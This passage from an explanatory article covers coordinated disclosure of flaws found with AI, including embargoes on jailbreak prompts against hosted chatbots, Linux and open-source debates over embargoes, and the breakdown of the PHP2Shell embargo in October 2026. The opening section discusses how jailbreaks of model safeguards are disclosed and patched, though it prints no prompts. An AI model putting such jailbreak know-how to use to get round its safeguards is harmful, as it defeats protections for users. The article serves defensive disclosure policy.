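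Other vendors need example prompts to train their own filters, and nobody outside the company can repeat the test without the prompts. But most of these people could receive them privately. The kernel's developers take a similar approach to software flaws found with AI. They want the report made public, but ask finders to withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers the flaw, and send it to maintainers on request. With a jailbreak, the difficult decision is when to publish the prompts after the hosted model has been repaired, because they may still work on an older version, another company's chatbot or a downloaded copy. A 30-day wait modelled on software patching may not be long enough.

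Harmful output should almost never be published, and waiting to publish it doesn't help much. A vendor can block the prompt that produced instructions for a weapon, but the instructions still work after the repair. A finder can show that a jailbreak is serious by letting a few vetted specialists grade the answers and publishing their grades. If the output is a way to exploit a previously unknown flaw in someone else's software, the finder has a separate flaw to report to each vendor. The AI company's repair does not protect the users of that software, so the second flaw needs its own embargo.

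### The argument that embargoes are failing

An embargo is useful only while the people outside it don't know about the flaw. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, asked the oss-security mailing list in April 2026 whether an embargo still had any point when the finder had used AI (*Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley 2026). AI-assisted researchers were flooding the projects with reports, and he was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find the same flaws.

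Stanley gave practical reasons the next day. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but they were handling so many reports privately that accidents were ending embargoes early. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to help write the fixes. Many more people could help if the reports were public from the start.

He also passed on three objections from colleagues. First, some business contracts promise that the AI company won't learn from a customer's prompts. Second, new data took about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the longest embargo. Third, AI services are slow and expensive, so saying that someone else could use them to find a flaw is much like saying that someone could find any flaw with enough time and money. The first two reasonably answer the fear that a model will absorb an embargoed report and repeat it to a stranger.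 They don't answer the simpler worry that two people will ask the same model to examine the same code.

Clemens Lang of Red Hat offered evidence for that worry when he replied that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaws to his team within the embargo period. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, proposed in May that the kernel's developers treat any security bug found by AI as public, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior developer, agreed because of all the duplicate reports. The kernel's instructions now require this, on the grounds that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day". By 20 May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle had pointed to developers of three DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses, who seemed to be reaching the same view.

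The effect of faster rediscovery is easy to calculate. If other people find a flaw independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, the chance that at least one of them finds it during an embargo of $T$ days is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If rediscoveries happen once every 100 days on average, the chance of one during an embargo is about 7% for a one-week embargo, 36% for 45 days and 59% for 90 days. If they happen once every ten days, the chance is about 50% for a week and 99% for 45 days. These rates are invented, but they show why the same evidence can lead people either to shorten an embargo or to give up on it.

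However, duplicate reports come from people who report flaws, and far fewer attackers may be running the same searches. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, a reply to Torvalds on the kernel's mailing list, argued that even a flaw anyone could find is hard to find until somebody announces it. His example was Dirty Frag, a flaw that its finders published with its own website before there was a patch. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since any program contains a finite number of bugs.

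Speakers at the CVE Program's July 2026 forum on AI and flaw-finding gave some support to both sides. Duplicate reports were one of the most common complaints, and repairs were not keeping up with discoveries. But Ken Williams of the chipmaker and software company Broadcom said that not everyone can afford the best models, and that outside reports sometimes arrive months after an organisation has found the same flaw itself. An embargo of a few weeks would have held in those cases. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security objected to the alarm altogether, because only a small fraction of published flaws need urgent action.

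Another response is to keep the embargoes and share the work. In June, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Red Hat, launched Akrites, a joint security team for important open-source projects, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

Automated tools can also find jailbreaks, as the 2023 attack showed, so long embargoes on them raise the same doubts. The vendor of a hosted model needs less time, though, because it can retrain a classifier and deploy it within days. An embargo of a week or two could be enough for a simple jailbreak, but it would be too short for one that exposes a basic weakness, or for a shared jailbreak that reaches the last vendor a month after the first.

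### How the PHP embargo broke

In October 2026, an embargo on two flaws in PHP failed in several of these ways at once. About 70% of websites use the PHP programming language, and the more serious flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP flaw had surfaced in a 2024 security audit, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, but nobody then knew how to use it to take over a server. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix that wouldn't break other people's code, and the work repeatedly stalled. Then the security company Calif audited PHP under an OpenAI programme and built a working attack, as Volker Dusch of the PHP Foundation told Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*. The delay after 2024 is a good argument for deadlines, but a stronger one for demonstrating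 that an attack works. OpenSSL's developers had also left a known defence switched off until someone demonstrated an attack that extracted a key.

*What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) gives the dates of the disclosure. The team opened a private advisory on 27 August and finished the repair, which touched 390 files, on 18 October. It planned to release the fix on 22 October. On the 20th, an anonymous post appeared on Hacker News, screenshots of it and of an attack tool spread on social media, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on the 21st, 55 days after opening the advisory. Under the kernel's rule, which counts from a finished fix, the embargo had lasted only three days.

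Close to 100 vendors knew about the attack before it was made public. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 87%.

The rumours were right that the danger was severe, but wrong about much of what people needed to know. Daubois writes that the most popular advice, to turn off a particular setting, applied only to the other flaw. None of the articles he read included the temporary protection that PHP's advisory listed first. A short official notice with the correct temporary protection might have helped on the 20th, although it would also have given attackers some information about the flaw.

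Chainguard, which supplies secure versions of open-source software, then published repaired copies of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes a post in which Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release. One of the original researchers had told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP. That night, Chainguard found the flaw itself by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt. Lorenc also said that other security companies had confirmed attacks in the wild, which he saw as a reason to release early.

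Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been probing, and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. Barnes agrees, arguing that no embargo could last if probing were enough to end it. There had been attempts to exploit the flaw, including one that Amazon recorded on 17 October, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). That was three days before the public leak, so someone outside the group may already have known about the flaw, unless the attempt was a test by one of its members. Either way, Chainguard's users got a fix six hours sooner, but during that time anyone could examine it while other distributors were still packaging their own.

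Lorenc's account of the first night may matter more than the dispute. If an AI model needed only a hint that something was wrong with PHP to find the flaw within hours, naming a product is riskier than Willis assumed when he promised that early notices would not help attackers. PHP is a large program, but a hint gives people a reason to pay for the search. A notice that names a chatbot reveals less, since people try to jailbreak well-known chatbots all the time.

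Mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. By 30 October, site owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. Some protected their websites by taking them offline on the day of the release. Many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, and the official patches cover only versions 8.2 to 8.5.
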